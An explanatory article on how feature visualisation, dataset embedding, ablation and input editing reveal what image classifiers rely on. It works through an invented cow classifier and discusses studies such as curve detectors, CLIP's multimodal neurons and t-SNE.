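# Feature visualisation and dataset embedding as combined evidence of what a neural network relies on

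## What it means to explain what a network relies on

Researchers use feature visualisation and dataset embedding to work out which properties of an input a trained neural network's outputs depend on. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many fitted numbers rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In feature visualisation, a researcher uses optimisation to synthesise an input, usually an image, that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. In dataset embedding, a researcher passes many real inputs through the network and arranges them, usually on a flat map, so that inputs with similar internal responses lie near each other.

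It matters what a network relies on because it can give right answers for reasons nobody intended. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, show three photographs of cows with the labels a commercial recognition service gave them. The service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For two pictures of cows by the sea it gave labels such as "water" and "beach", and "cow" was not among the five most confident labels for either. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe grass in such cases as a shortcut, a cue that works well on ordinary test pictures but fails when the surroundings change. Later networks also rely on such cues. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, report that CLIP, a model trained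 to match images with text, recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

### Layers, units and channels

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. The picture enters as a grid of numbers, each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer's numbers are the scores. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the grid to produce a new grid, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. In the fully connected layers that usually follow, each neuron outputs one number. "Unit" means either a single neuron or a whole channel, and a unit's activation is its response to an input.

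In *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) built a modest-sized network, with about 3.5 million trainable parameters, to separate two types of white blood cell. Its input is an image of 78 by 78 pixels with two colour channels. Ten convolutional layers shrink the image and increase the number of channels to as many as 256, and fully connected layers then reduce the result to two probabilities. Webb and colleagues printed the filters of the first two layers and found that looking at them gave little or no information, which is why researchers mostly study a network's responses instead.

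An invented cow classifier is small enough to work through by hand. Its last layer before the output has three units. Unit 1 responds to grass, unit 2 to the muzzle of a cow, and unit 3 to sand, though a researcher who opens the network sees only numbers. The classifier computes

cow score = 0.5 × unit 1 + 0.5 × unit 2

and reports a cow when the score is above 5. So it recognises cows partly by grass.

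### One row per photograph, one column per unit

Five photographs produce these activations:

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown cow in a pasture | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| White cow in a pasture | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Empty meadow | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow on a beach | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Each row is an activation vector, the list of all units' responses in one layer to one input. With three units, a row is also a point in a space with three axes. A layer of 256 units gives a space with 256 axes, called the layer's activation space. If the unit is a channel, its response is a grid of numbers, and the researcher must choose whether to enter it as one total, as a separate row for each patch of the image, or number by number in one long row. Webb and colleagues used long rows to compare whole images at early layers.

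Feature visualisation concerns a column. Unit 1's top examples are the photographs with the highest entries in column 1, the white cow and the empty meadow. However, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that when a picture of a bird on a branch excites a unit, it does not show which of the two the unit is responding to. A researcher can search far beyond the pictures in the dataset by synthesising an image. For unit 1, the result would probably be a field of green, blade-like texture with no animal in it.

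Dataset embedding compares rows. The straight-line distance between the two pasture cows is √(1² + 1²), about 1.4. The brown cow is about 6.1 from the empty meadow and about 10.6 from the cow on the beach. A map that preserves these distances puts the pasture cows nearer to a field without animals than to another cow.

The columns determine the distances, but different columns can produce the same distances. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) makes this point about brains, where neuroscientists have long studied both what single neurons respond to and how far apart the response patterns of whole populations lie. In the cow classifier, we can replace units 1 and 2 with one unit that computes (unit 1 + unit 2)/√2 and another that computes (unit 1 − unit 2)/√2. This only rotates the axes, so the distances and the map stay the same, but no unit now responds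 to grass alone.

### Exciting, grouping and relying

In a table of activations with a row for each input and a column for each unit, a unit's column shows what excites it, and comparing rows shows which inputs the network represents similarly. The table is not enough to show what the output depends on.

A second classifier could have the same layers up to this point, and therefore the same table, but compute its cow score as 1.2 × unit 2, so that it relies only on muzzles. A synthesised image for unit 1 would show the same grass in both classifiers, and a map of the photographs would show the same separation between meadow and beach, because neither the image nor the map depends on the weights between this layer and the score. Unit 3 does much to separate the beach and meadow photographs on the map, yet it has no effect on the score in either classifier.

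Ordinary accuracy tests do not distinguish the two classifiers either. Both are right every time on pasture cows, empty meadows and empty beaches. They differ only on the cow on the beach, which scores 3 in the classifier that uses grass and 7.2 in the one that uses muzzles alone. Geirhos and colleagues make the same argument with stars and moons, which a network can sort by shape, size or position in the frame. Test pictures drawn in the same way as the training pictures cannot show which of these it uses.

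A researcher could visualise the cow score itself instead of a hidden unit. The optimisation would then take the final weights into account, so grass should appear in the image for one classifier and not for the other. This is better evidence, but it comes from a synthetic picture, and such pictures usually need an added preference for natural-looking images before people can read them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a strong preference makes it unclear whether a visible feature comes from the network or from the preference. In their best example, they synthesised images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch" and got branches without birds. They then removed the bird from a real photograph with an image editor, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The edit tested what the visualisation had suggested, though they print only one such photograph.

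This motivates defining reliance by intervention. A network relies on a feature if changing that feature, in the input or inside the network, changes its output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain the general principle using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Whether A goes together with B is on the lowest rung, whether changing A changes B is on the next, and evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The map of cow photographs belongs on the lowest rung. Feature visualisation is slightly harder to place because the optimisation does change the pixels, but for a hidden unit it measures the effect on the unit's response, not on the network's output.

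### Ablation, attribution and input editing

To change a feature inside the network, researchers use ablation: they switch off or replace part of the network's activity and see what happens to the output. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) traces the idea to neuroscience, where experimenters damage neural tissue in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer. In the cow classifier one can set unit 1 to zero, or to 5.2, its average over the five photographs:

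| Photograph | Score, intact | Score, unit 1 at zero | Score, unit 1 at its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown cow in a pasture | 7 | 3 | 5.6 |
| White cow in a pasture | 7 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Empty meadow | 4.5 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Cow on a beach | 3 | 3 | 5.6 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |

Setting unit 1 to zero and setting it to its average both change the scores, so both show that the classifier relies on it. Neither would change anything in the muzzle-only classifier. But the two replacements give opposite impressions of how much the unit matters. The classifier misses every cow when the unit is set to zero, but finds all three when it is set to the average, including the one on the beach that it missed before. The choice of replacement is also unsettled for real networks. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several options, including zero, the average, a value taken from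 another random input, and a constant chosen by optimisation.

Ablations of real classifiers have found dependences much like the one on grass. In a network trained to recognise scenes, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that the four units whose removal most reduced accuracy on "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Keeping only the 20 most important of the layer's 512 units lowered accuracy on that label by just 3.7 percentage points, while accuracy over all scenes fell to 2.1%. Reliance therefore has to be measured for a specific class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) likewise found that removing one unit barely changed overall accuracy but could cut accuracy on a single class by as much as 50%.

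Attribution is related to ablation but takes less computation. It estimates how much a unit, an activation vector or a region of the input contributed to a given output. For the brown cow, unit 1 contributes 0.5 × 8 = 4 of the 7 points, and setting the unit to zero lowers the score by the same amount. The two match exactly only because the score is a plain sum. When later layers combine units in more complicated ways, attribution and ablation can give different results. Webb and colleagues tried several attribution methods on their cell classifier but published none of the results, partly because they could not judge whether the output made sense.

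An ablation shows that the network relies on a unit, but further evidence is needed to show that the unit represents grass. Unit 1 might respond to the colour green or to fine vertical texture, and the numbers in the table would be the same. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) stress this problem in *From Activation to Intervention* for properties that occur together in the same places, such as the colour and texture of a bird's plumage, because a change in the predicted label does not identify which property the altered part of the network represented.

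In input editing, the researcher changes the picture, keeps the network as it is, and compares the outputs. If someone paints sand over the pasture behind the brown cow, the picture's row becomes roughly that of the cow on the beach, and the score falls from 7 to 3. However, it is difficult to change only one thing. This edit adds sand as well as removing grass, so it would lower the score in a classifier that treated sand as evidence against cows, even if grass had never mattered.

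To measure how far a system identifies individual jaguars by their surroundings, *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) first blacked out the animal, but this left a jaguar-shaped hole that is itself a clue. A second version filled the hole with generated scenery, using three random seeds in case the particular filling affected the result. Generated fillings bring their own risk, because they reflect patterns the generator learned in training, and the generator may also alter things outside the marked area. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which deletes objects from scenes to see how 19 image-describing models respond, therefore repeated its evaluation with a second, quite different generator.

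Testing a network on naturally different pictures avoids editing them, but gives no control over what else changes along with the background. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and its error rate was 19% at camera locations it had seen in training and 41% at new ones. A new location has a new background, but also different lighting and sometimes a different camera. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error still rose from 8% to 20%, so unfamiliar scenery around the animal cannot fully explain the rise. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects more generally to using accuracy to measure background reliance, since a model may also fail because it confuses two similar species.

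### Four views of the evidence

Some researchers start with single units, hoping to explain the network from its parts once they learn what each unit responds to. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) lists assumptions that can go unstated in this approach, including that a unit is responsible for a clearly defined part of the task. The grass unit in the muzzle-only classifier is a counterexample, because it is not responsible for any part of the task.

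Another view starts from the arrangement of the dataset, because later layers receive the whole activation vector, not single units in isolation. The strongest support for this view comes from Kriegeskorte and Wei, who argue that the distances between response patterns capture the information available for any later stage to read out. But a network may not use all the information available to it, just as neither cow classifier uses the sand.

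A third group of studies combines the two methods, using synthesised images to help interpret regions of the map and the map to find the real inputs associated with a unit's response. Webb and colleagues did this for blood cells, and *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) does it for images of tissue, with the caution that the results are not "faithful reconstructions of internal decision mechanisms".

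On the strictest view, only interventions count as evidence of reliance. Li and colleagues come close to this view in practice. Their automated system proposes a feature that a classifier may depend on, generates and edits images to test the proposal, and revises it when the scores do not fit. To form a proposal, though, the system can also use the older, observational method of retrieving the real images that score highest. Joshi and colleagues note that even a successful intervention establishes an effect only under the conditions tested, and does not show that the researcher has found the only mechanism or that the effect will hold elsewhere.

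## The case for studying single units

A researcher testing what a classifier relies on must first choose a feature to change, and a photograph contains too many candidates to try them all. People who study single units expect the units to narrow the choice. If the output depends on a unit, the pattern that excites that unit is a good candidate for a feature the network relies on. Feature visualisation is their main tool for finding the pattern.

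### Searching for a preferred input

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method under the name activation maximisation. They had considered looking at the dataset images that excite a unit most, but did not know how many to keep or how to work out what the images had in common. So they searched among all possible inputs instead:

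x* = arg max h(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the list of pixel values, h(x) is the unit's activation, and "arg max" means the x for which h(x) is largest. ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. The network's trained weights do not change.

The limit on length matters even for a unit that sees only two pixels and computes 3 × pixel 1 + 4 × pixel 2. Without a limit, doubling both pixels doubles the activation, so there is no best input. If the length must be 1, the best input is (0.6, 0.8), which gives an activation of 5, while putting everything into pixel 2 gives only 4. The answer has the same proportions as the weights. This holds for any unit in the first layer, so there the search merely reproduces the unit's filter. Deeper units have no such formula, and the researcher has to search step by step:

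1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel's value rose slightly.
3. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Rescale the image to length ρ. Erhan and colleagues used the average length of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises any more.

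They tried this on two kinds of network, using handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural photographs of 12 by 12. For each unit they started from nine random images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, even for units in the third layer. When they fed each unit's pattern back into the network, it mostly activated that unit and few others. But with patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer converged on a single pattern.

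The same search works for a whole channel, a whole layer or the score for a label. For a label, the search can raise either the raw score or the probability that the network computes from all the scores. It can raise the probability just by making the other labels less likely, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better pictures from raw scores. But Nguyen and colleagues note that an image made to raise the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" as well, so it may not show how the network tells the two antelopes apart.

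### Why the plain method produces noise

In larger image classifiers, the plain search usually fails to produce a readable picture. Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "bell pepper" output of a classifier called CaffeNet and got an image that the network labelled a bell pepper but that looks to a person like coloured static. This is called high-frequency noise because the values jump from one pixel to the next. Olah and colleagues got noise even when they tuned the step size carefully.

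Researchers do not fully understand why searching for an image that activates a unit produces noise. Part of the cause seems to be how convolutional networks shrink their grids, either by moving a filter several pixels at a time or by pooling each small block of values into one. The gradient passing back through such a layer is larger at some positions than at their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern, and the search copies this pattern into the image. The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong label. If the search starts from a photograph of a school bus instead of a random image, it can end with a picture that still looks like a bus but that the network labels as an ostrich.

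The noise is a true finding about the unit, which really does respond to it. But such images do not occur in ordinary use, so they are little help in understanding what the network does with photographs. Researchers therefore add a penalty R(x), which is large for images they consider unnatural, and search for

x* = arg max [h(x) − R(x)]

Anything the penalty R adds to the picture comes from the researcher, not the unit. The same is true of anything added by remedies that change the search without an explicit penalty.

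Frequency penalties build in the assumption that images are smooth. One version adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and subtracts the total from the objective. Another blurs the image slightly at every step. Both suppress real edges along with the noise, so a unit that detects fine texture may appear to respond most strongly to something softer. A filter that blurs flat areas but preserves edges reduces this problem.

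**Random shifts and rotations** build in the assumption that small movements do not matter. Before each step, the program moves, turns or resizes the image a little, so only patterns that excite the unit in all these versions can build up. This removes most noise that depends on exact pixel positions, but it would also hide any real sensitivity to exact position.

**Optimising in the Fourier basis** is harder to classify. Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that change at every pixel. Olah and colleagues adjust the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, with a scaling that makes the fine waves slower to change. They also separate the colours according to how they vary together in the training images. In principle the same images still excite the unit most, but the search can stop at many local peaks, and its route affects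 which one it reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their method only speeds up the search or also favours certain images, though it did seem to reduce noise when they used no other remedy. For most of their pictures they combined it with random transformations over 2,560 steps, shifting the image by up to 16 pixels and then up to 8, rotating it by up to 5 degrees, and changing its size by up to 5%.

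**Learned image priors** produce by far the most natural images. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator network, G, that learned to turn a list of 4,096 numbers, z, into a realistic picture. The search runs over z, so it can only find images G(z) that the generator is able to draw. Weaker remedies tend to scatter several pieces of bell pepper across the picture. This might mean that the classifier learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin, or that a pixel-by-pixel search is bad at assembling a whole object. A generator trained on photographs would tend to draw whole peppers in either case, so its images do little to distinguish the two explanations.

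There is some evidence that a learned prior does not completely hide a network's own preferences. Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped, then visualised its units with the generator. The pictures had the swapped colours, so the network's preferences can override the generator's for colour. The experiment does not show how often they do so for shape.

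Olah and colleagues place all these remedies on one scale, which runs from an unrestricted search to a search through the dataset itself. Images from the dataset are all realistic but may contain things that don't affect the unit.

### Separating causes from correlates

That scale is also why Olah and colleagues prefer optimisation to top examples alone because, they write, it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Most top examples for the grass unit in the invented cow classifier would show sky above the grass, and many would show cows. If the sky has no effect on the unit, the gradient for the sky pixels is zero, and the search will never add a sky. A generator trained on photographs might still add one, because it learned that meadows appear with skies, so the argument is stronger for weak restrictions on the search than for strong ones.

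Researchers can also use optimisation to answer questions for which no photograph exists, such as how an image would have to change for a second unit to respond as well. Olah and colleagues optimised an image to activate both a unit for black-and-white images and a unit for mosaics, and got a black-and-white mosaic.

A visualisation can help a researcher choose the right test of what the network relies on. Suppose the cow score falls when the grass unit is ablated. Someone who has seen only the unit's top examples could reasonably guess that it represents open countryside, paint out the sky, find that the score stays the same, and conclude that the scenery does not matter. A visualisation that shows only grass makes that mistake less likely.

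A visualisation can also suggest a dependence that nobody had thought to look for. Nguyen and colleagues describe a network that labels the activity in a video. When they synthesised a video to strongly activate the unit for a basketball game, its frames did not follow on from one another, which suggested that the network ignored the order of events. They then shuffled the frames of real videos, and the network gave similar labels to the shuffled and unshuffled versions. As with the captioning network that reported missing birds, the visualisation prompted the test that established the point.

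In both of these cases the researchers visualised an output, but visualising a hidden unit does not show how it is linked to the output. Olah and colleagues visualised every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the blog post that accompanied their article, describes a progression from edges through textures and patterns to parts of objects. A few months later, Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* conceded that this work had not explained how these units connect to what the network does in practice, which was an important omission.

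### The curve detector study

Researchers disagreed about whether units represent features that people can describe. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) responded by testing, as thoroughly as they could, the modest claim that ten units in one layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) detect curves. The network was trained only to label photographs correctly, so it had not been explicitly trained to detect curves.

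The researchers divided the claim that certain units detect curves into four parts, each of which could be false independently of the others: curves themselves excite the units, rather than something that accompanies curves; the units respond to many kinds of curve; they have no unrelated second function; and together they cover every orientation. Feature visualisation supported the first and third parts because it always produced curves, even when the researchers set the search to favour images that differed from one another.

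However, the input that excites a unit most might be unlike the inputs it usually responds to, so they examined how one of the ten, unit 379, responds to real images. It is active in about 11% of cases. Many of the images that excite it most show clocks, so a researcher who saw only those images might have called it a clock detector. To find which part of each image excited the unit, they attributed its activation to the previous layer. Before the final cut-off at zero, the unit's activation is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so each contribution is easy to calculate. When they visualised the contributions, they found curves.

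Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had excited the unit. His categories were curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The categories separated well by activation, and the images that excited the unit strongly were reliably curves. But when the unit is active, it is usually only weakly active, and he had labelled many of those images as unrelated. Weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total.

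That figure is less impressive than one might expect from the pictures. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. They have some evidence for this, since the attribution pictures revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and he had begun to see afterimages from looking at so many curves. Their explanation would be more convincing if someone unaware of the hypothesis had relabelled the same images.

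The experiments with drawn images are the best evidence in the study, because the researchers controlled exactly what changed. They drew curves by computer and varied the orientation and curvature. The curves that most excited unit 379 had the orientation and curvature shown in the visualisation, and they raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. Changing the colour made little difference. Angles excited the unit less than curves did, and rounding off an angle increased the response. When the researchers rotated natural images, each of the ten units responded most around its own preferred orientation, and as one unit stopped responding, another started.

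The drawn curves also showed that changes in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice could move the response by several standard deviations. The visualisations had not shown this, and a search that randomly rotates the image at every step is unlikely to reveal such fragility.

In the next layer, each method helped correct conclusions drawn from the other. Unit 406 looked like a detector of upward-facing curves, but it also responded, puzzlingly, at two other angles. The images that activated it most showed the tops of cups and pans seen from the side and above, so Cammarata and colleagues reinterpreted it as a detector of tilted circles.

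They conclude that if every perspective agrees, "it's unlikely we're missing something big". That seems right about what excites these ten units. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went on to reconstruct the curve-detecting algorithm from the network's weights. To find out whether InceptionV1 needs curves to label a given photograph, a researcher would still have to switch off the curve units and check whether the label changes.

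### Written labels that mislead CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, working from single units to the model's output. They examined the last convolutional layer on the image side of several CLIP models. For each unit, they looked at feature visualisations, top examples, and the English words that activated the unit most when drawn as images. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 units to be interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated kinds of input, and 6% made no sense to them.

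Many of the units responded to a subject in whatever form it appeared. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man, and the written word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and, according to OpenAI's own summary of the work, to a row of three dollar signs.

If a unit responds to a written word as it does to the thing the word names, writing on an object might change how CLIP classifies it. Goh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They printed the same text eight times on each photograph, in the same positions, which altered about 7 to 8% of the pixels. A simple classifier that computes weighted sums of CLIP's activations then labelled each photograph. Without the text, it labelled 74.2% of them correctly.

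| Text added | Label the text was meant to produce | Source of the idea | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | Inspecting units | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Trying out label names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | Inspecting units | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | Inspecting units | 36.4% |

An attack succeeded only if the classifier chose the intended label and had not already chosen it for the untouched photograph. The text's damage to the picture therefore cannot explain the result, because covering random parts of a dog would be unlikely to make the classifier choose "piggy bank" so often. This is good evidence that the classifier relies on writing, where reliance is defined as the effect of an intervention.

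It is less clear how much credit feature visualisation deserves. According to the list of contributions published with the article by Goh and colleagues, two of them found the Spider-Man unit among the top examples, and Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that CLIP was learning to read. He proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. A search through the label names, without any study of units, also found effective attacks. But that search could not have found "meow" or the dollar signs, which came from inspecting units and are not label names.

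The result also does not prove that the dollar signs have their effect through the piggy-bank unit. A direct test would add the dollar signs while holding that unit at its original value. Goh and colleagues did intervene on units in another part of the study, which examined how CLIP represents emotion words. They gave CLIP a blank image, raised the activity of the unit that seemed to contribute most to a given word, and confirmed that the word's score went up. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) later reported similar units in a language model that receives images, and found that altering their activity can remove concepts from the model's captions.

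CLIP models released after the originals are still vulnerable to text inserted into images, according to *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025). Developers now use CLIP models in medicine and content moderation, and as components of larger systems.

### What the advocates concede

Studying single units takes a lot of work. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on their curve detectors but spent months, and the CLIP layer that Goh and colleagues studied most closely has about 2,500 units. Cammarata and colleagues reply that a full investigation is seldom necessary, because a visualisation and some top examples usually show a unit's main function at a glance, and that their own first impression of the curve units was right. The clocks and the tilted cups suggest that first impressions based on only one of these methods are less reliable.

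One visualisation is often not enough to show what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose preferred image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When they generated several different images for the unit, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. The dataset examples that activated the unit most were consistent with this, and included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. But requiring the images to differ can introduce unrelated details, including eyes, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how different the images should be.

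Even a varied set of preferred images shows only what excites a unit strongly. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for a CLIP unit that responds to parts of Africa. Its strongest responses were to flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium-strength responses were much more common and seemed to be mostly to people's ethnicity. These probably matter more to someone worried about bias in CLIP, but a search for the images that excite the unit most misses them.

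The most serious concession is that units work together. Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and took such cases as a sign that single units may not be the right things to study. They found that random directions (arbitrary weighted combinations of units) often looked interpretable too, though less often than single units. They had "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful directions. Gorton (2024) returned to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, models that learn a large set of directions from the activations, and found that at least some of the units that nobody had been able to interpret help represent interpretable features.

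Studying single units also has practical limits. Goh and colleagues had difficulty getting feature visualisation to work on the largest CLIP models, for reasons they could not identify. Some of what CLIP represents also did not show up in any unit they examined. OpenAI reports that CLIP could often recognise that a personal photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood. The researchers found no San Francisco unit when they looked for one, and they could not represent the city by combining units for things like "California" and "city". They suspect that the information lies in a direction in activation space, or in a more complicated arrangement of points.

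## The case for studying the whole dataset

Comparing whole activation vectors may reveal information that appears in no single unit, such as whatever lets CLIP recognise San Francisco. Suppose two groups of photographs differ by only 0.5 on each of a layer's 256 units. This difference is easy to miss in any one unit, but the distance between the groups is 0.5 × √256 = 8.

People who study whole datasets try to explain activation vectors rather than individual units, because each response in the next layer usually depends on many units at once. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) compares units to letters. English words are all spelled with the same 26 letters, but a learner can find out far more about what English can express by studying the words.

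Researchers can also compare vectors without choosing a feature in advance. An embedding requires only the inputs and the network, and it can reveal unlabelled subgroups within a class, inputs that are mislabelled or that the network confuses, and the layer at which the classes separate.

### From activation vectors to a map

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Pass some hundreds or thousands of inputs through the trained network and record each one's activation vector in a chosen layer.
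2. Measure the distance between the vectors, usually in a straight line.
3. Run an algorithm that gives each input a position on a flat map, so that inputs with similar vectors land near each other.
4. Colour the points by class, by whether the network labelled them correctly, or by how confident it was.

The algorithm normally does not see the class labels, so points of one class end up together only if their vectors are similar. *Visualizing histopathologic deep learning classification and anomaly detection*, for example, shows each tissue image as a point, with a different colour for each of 13 tissue types. Webb and colleagues shaded misclassified blood cells darker and sized each point by the network's certainty. They also replaced the points with small pictures of the cells, which revealed several groups of similarly shaped cells within the dataset. Researchers still make such maps,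 as in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, a 2026 study of tissue images.

The third step loses information because a flat map cannot preserve every distance between vectors with hundreds of entries. Algorithms for this step differ in which distances they are designed to preserve.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in activation space along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most. It plots each vector's position along the two. For the five photographs given to the invented cow classifier, the first direction is roughly 0.75 × unit 1 − 0.65 × unit 3, a contrast between grass and sand. It accounts for about 80% of the variance. The second is almost entirely unit 2, which responds to muzzles. Together they account for nearly all the variance, so a PCA map of these photographs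 would be very accurate.

A real layer has far more than three units, and two directions usually leave out a lot. PCA also prioritises keeping dissimilar inputs far apart, whereas someone looking for groups cares more about which inputs are closest. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced an algorithm that concentrates on near neighbours. They still used PCA first, reducing each input to 30 numbers to save time and suppress some noise.

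### Neighbour probabilities in t-SNE

The name t-SNE is short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. The algorithm first turns distances into probabilities. Imagine that each input picks another input as its neighbour at random, but favours those nearby. The probability that input i picks input j is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), summed over all k ≠ i

Here xᵢ is the activation vector of input i. The function exp(−d²/2σ²) is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which falls quickly as the distance d grows. σᵢ sets the width of the curve around input i. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

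Take the brown cow in the pasture and let σ = 4, so that 2σ² = 32. The squared distance to the white cow is 2, which gives exp(−2/32) = 0.939. The empty meadow gives exp(−37/32) = 0.315, and the two beach photographs give 0.029 and 0.006. These four numbers add up to 1.289, so the brown cow picks the white cow with probability 0.939 / 1.289 = 0.729. Other widths give quite different probabilities:

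| Possible neighbour of the brown cow | Squared distance | σ = 2 | σ = 4 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cow in a pasture | 2 | 0.988 | 0.729 | 0.350 |
| Empty meadow | 37 | 0.012 | 0.244 | 0.294 |
| Cow on a beach | 113 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.201 |
| Empty beach | 164 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.156 |
| Perplexity | | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

The user controls the width by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the effective number of neighbours. It is defined as 2^H, where H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. For each input, the program searches for the σᵢ that gives the chosen perplexity, so the curve is narrower where inputs lie close together. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values.

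The probability that i picks j, p(j|i), usually differs from the probability that j picks i, p(i|j). An outlier has to pick some neighbour, even one that would hardly ever pick it. The algorithm combines the two probabilities as pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of inputs. This gives even an outlier enough weight in the calculation to determine its position.

### Placing the points

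The algorithm also calculates a similarity between the positions yᵢ and yⱼ on the map:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹, summed over all k ≠ l

The curve 1/(1 + d²) comes from Student's t-distribution, the "t" in t-SNE. It has heavy tails, so it falls much more slowly than a Gaussian at large distances. Before the division, a similarity of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of about 2.1 under the Gaussian exp(−d²) and about 10 under 1/(1 + d²).

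van der Maaten and Hinton chose this curve to deal with what they call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be equally far from one another, while on a flat map only three can. Doubling the radius around a point gives 1,024 times as much space in ten dimensions, but only four times as much on the map. An input can therefore have many more moderately distant companions than the map has room for at the right distance. An earlier version of the algorithm, which used a Gaussian on the map as well, tended to crush the points together in the middle. With the heavy-tailed curve, moderately dissimilar inputs can lie much further apart, which leaves gaps between groups. The width of those gaps generally has no meaning, as Webb and colleagues warn.

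To make the map's similarities match the original ones, t-SNE minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

C is zero if the two sets agree exactly. Suppose two inputs are close neighbours, with p = 0.2, but the map separates them so that q = 0.02. With natural logarithms, the pair adds 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.46 to C. If instead p is 0.02 and q is 0.2, the pair itself adds about −0.05. The mistake still raises C indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1, and a large q for a pair that is not very similar leaves less for the other pairs. So t-SNE puts much more weight on keeping neighbours together than on keeping dissimilar inputs apart.

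The program starts with random positions near the centre and moves the points step by step, as if a spring joined every pair. A spring pulls when p is greater than q and pushes when q is greater than p. Van der Maaten and Hinton used 1,000 steps. Different starting positions can produce different maps, though the two researchers found the maps' quality varied little from run to run.

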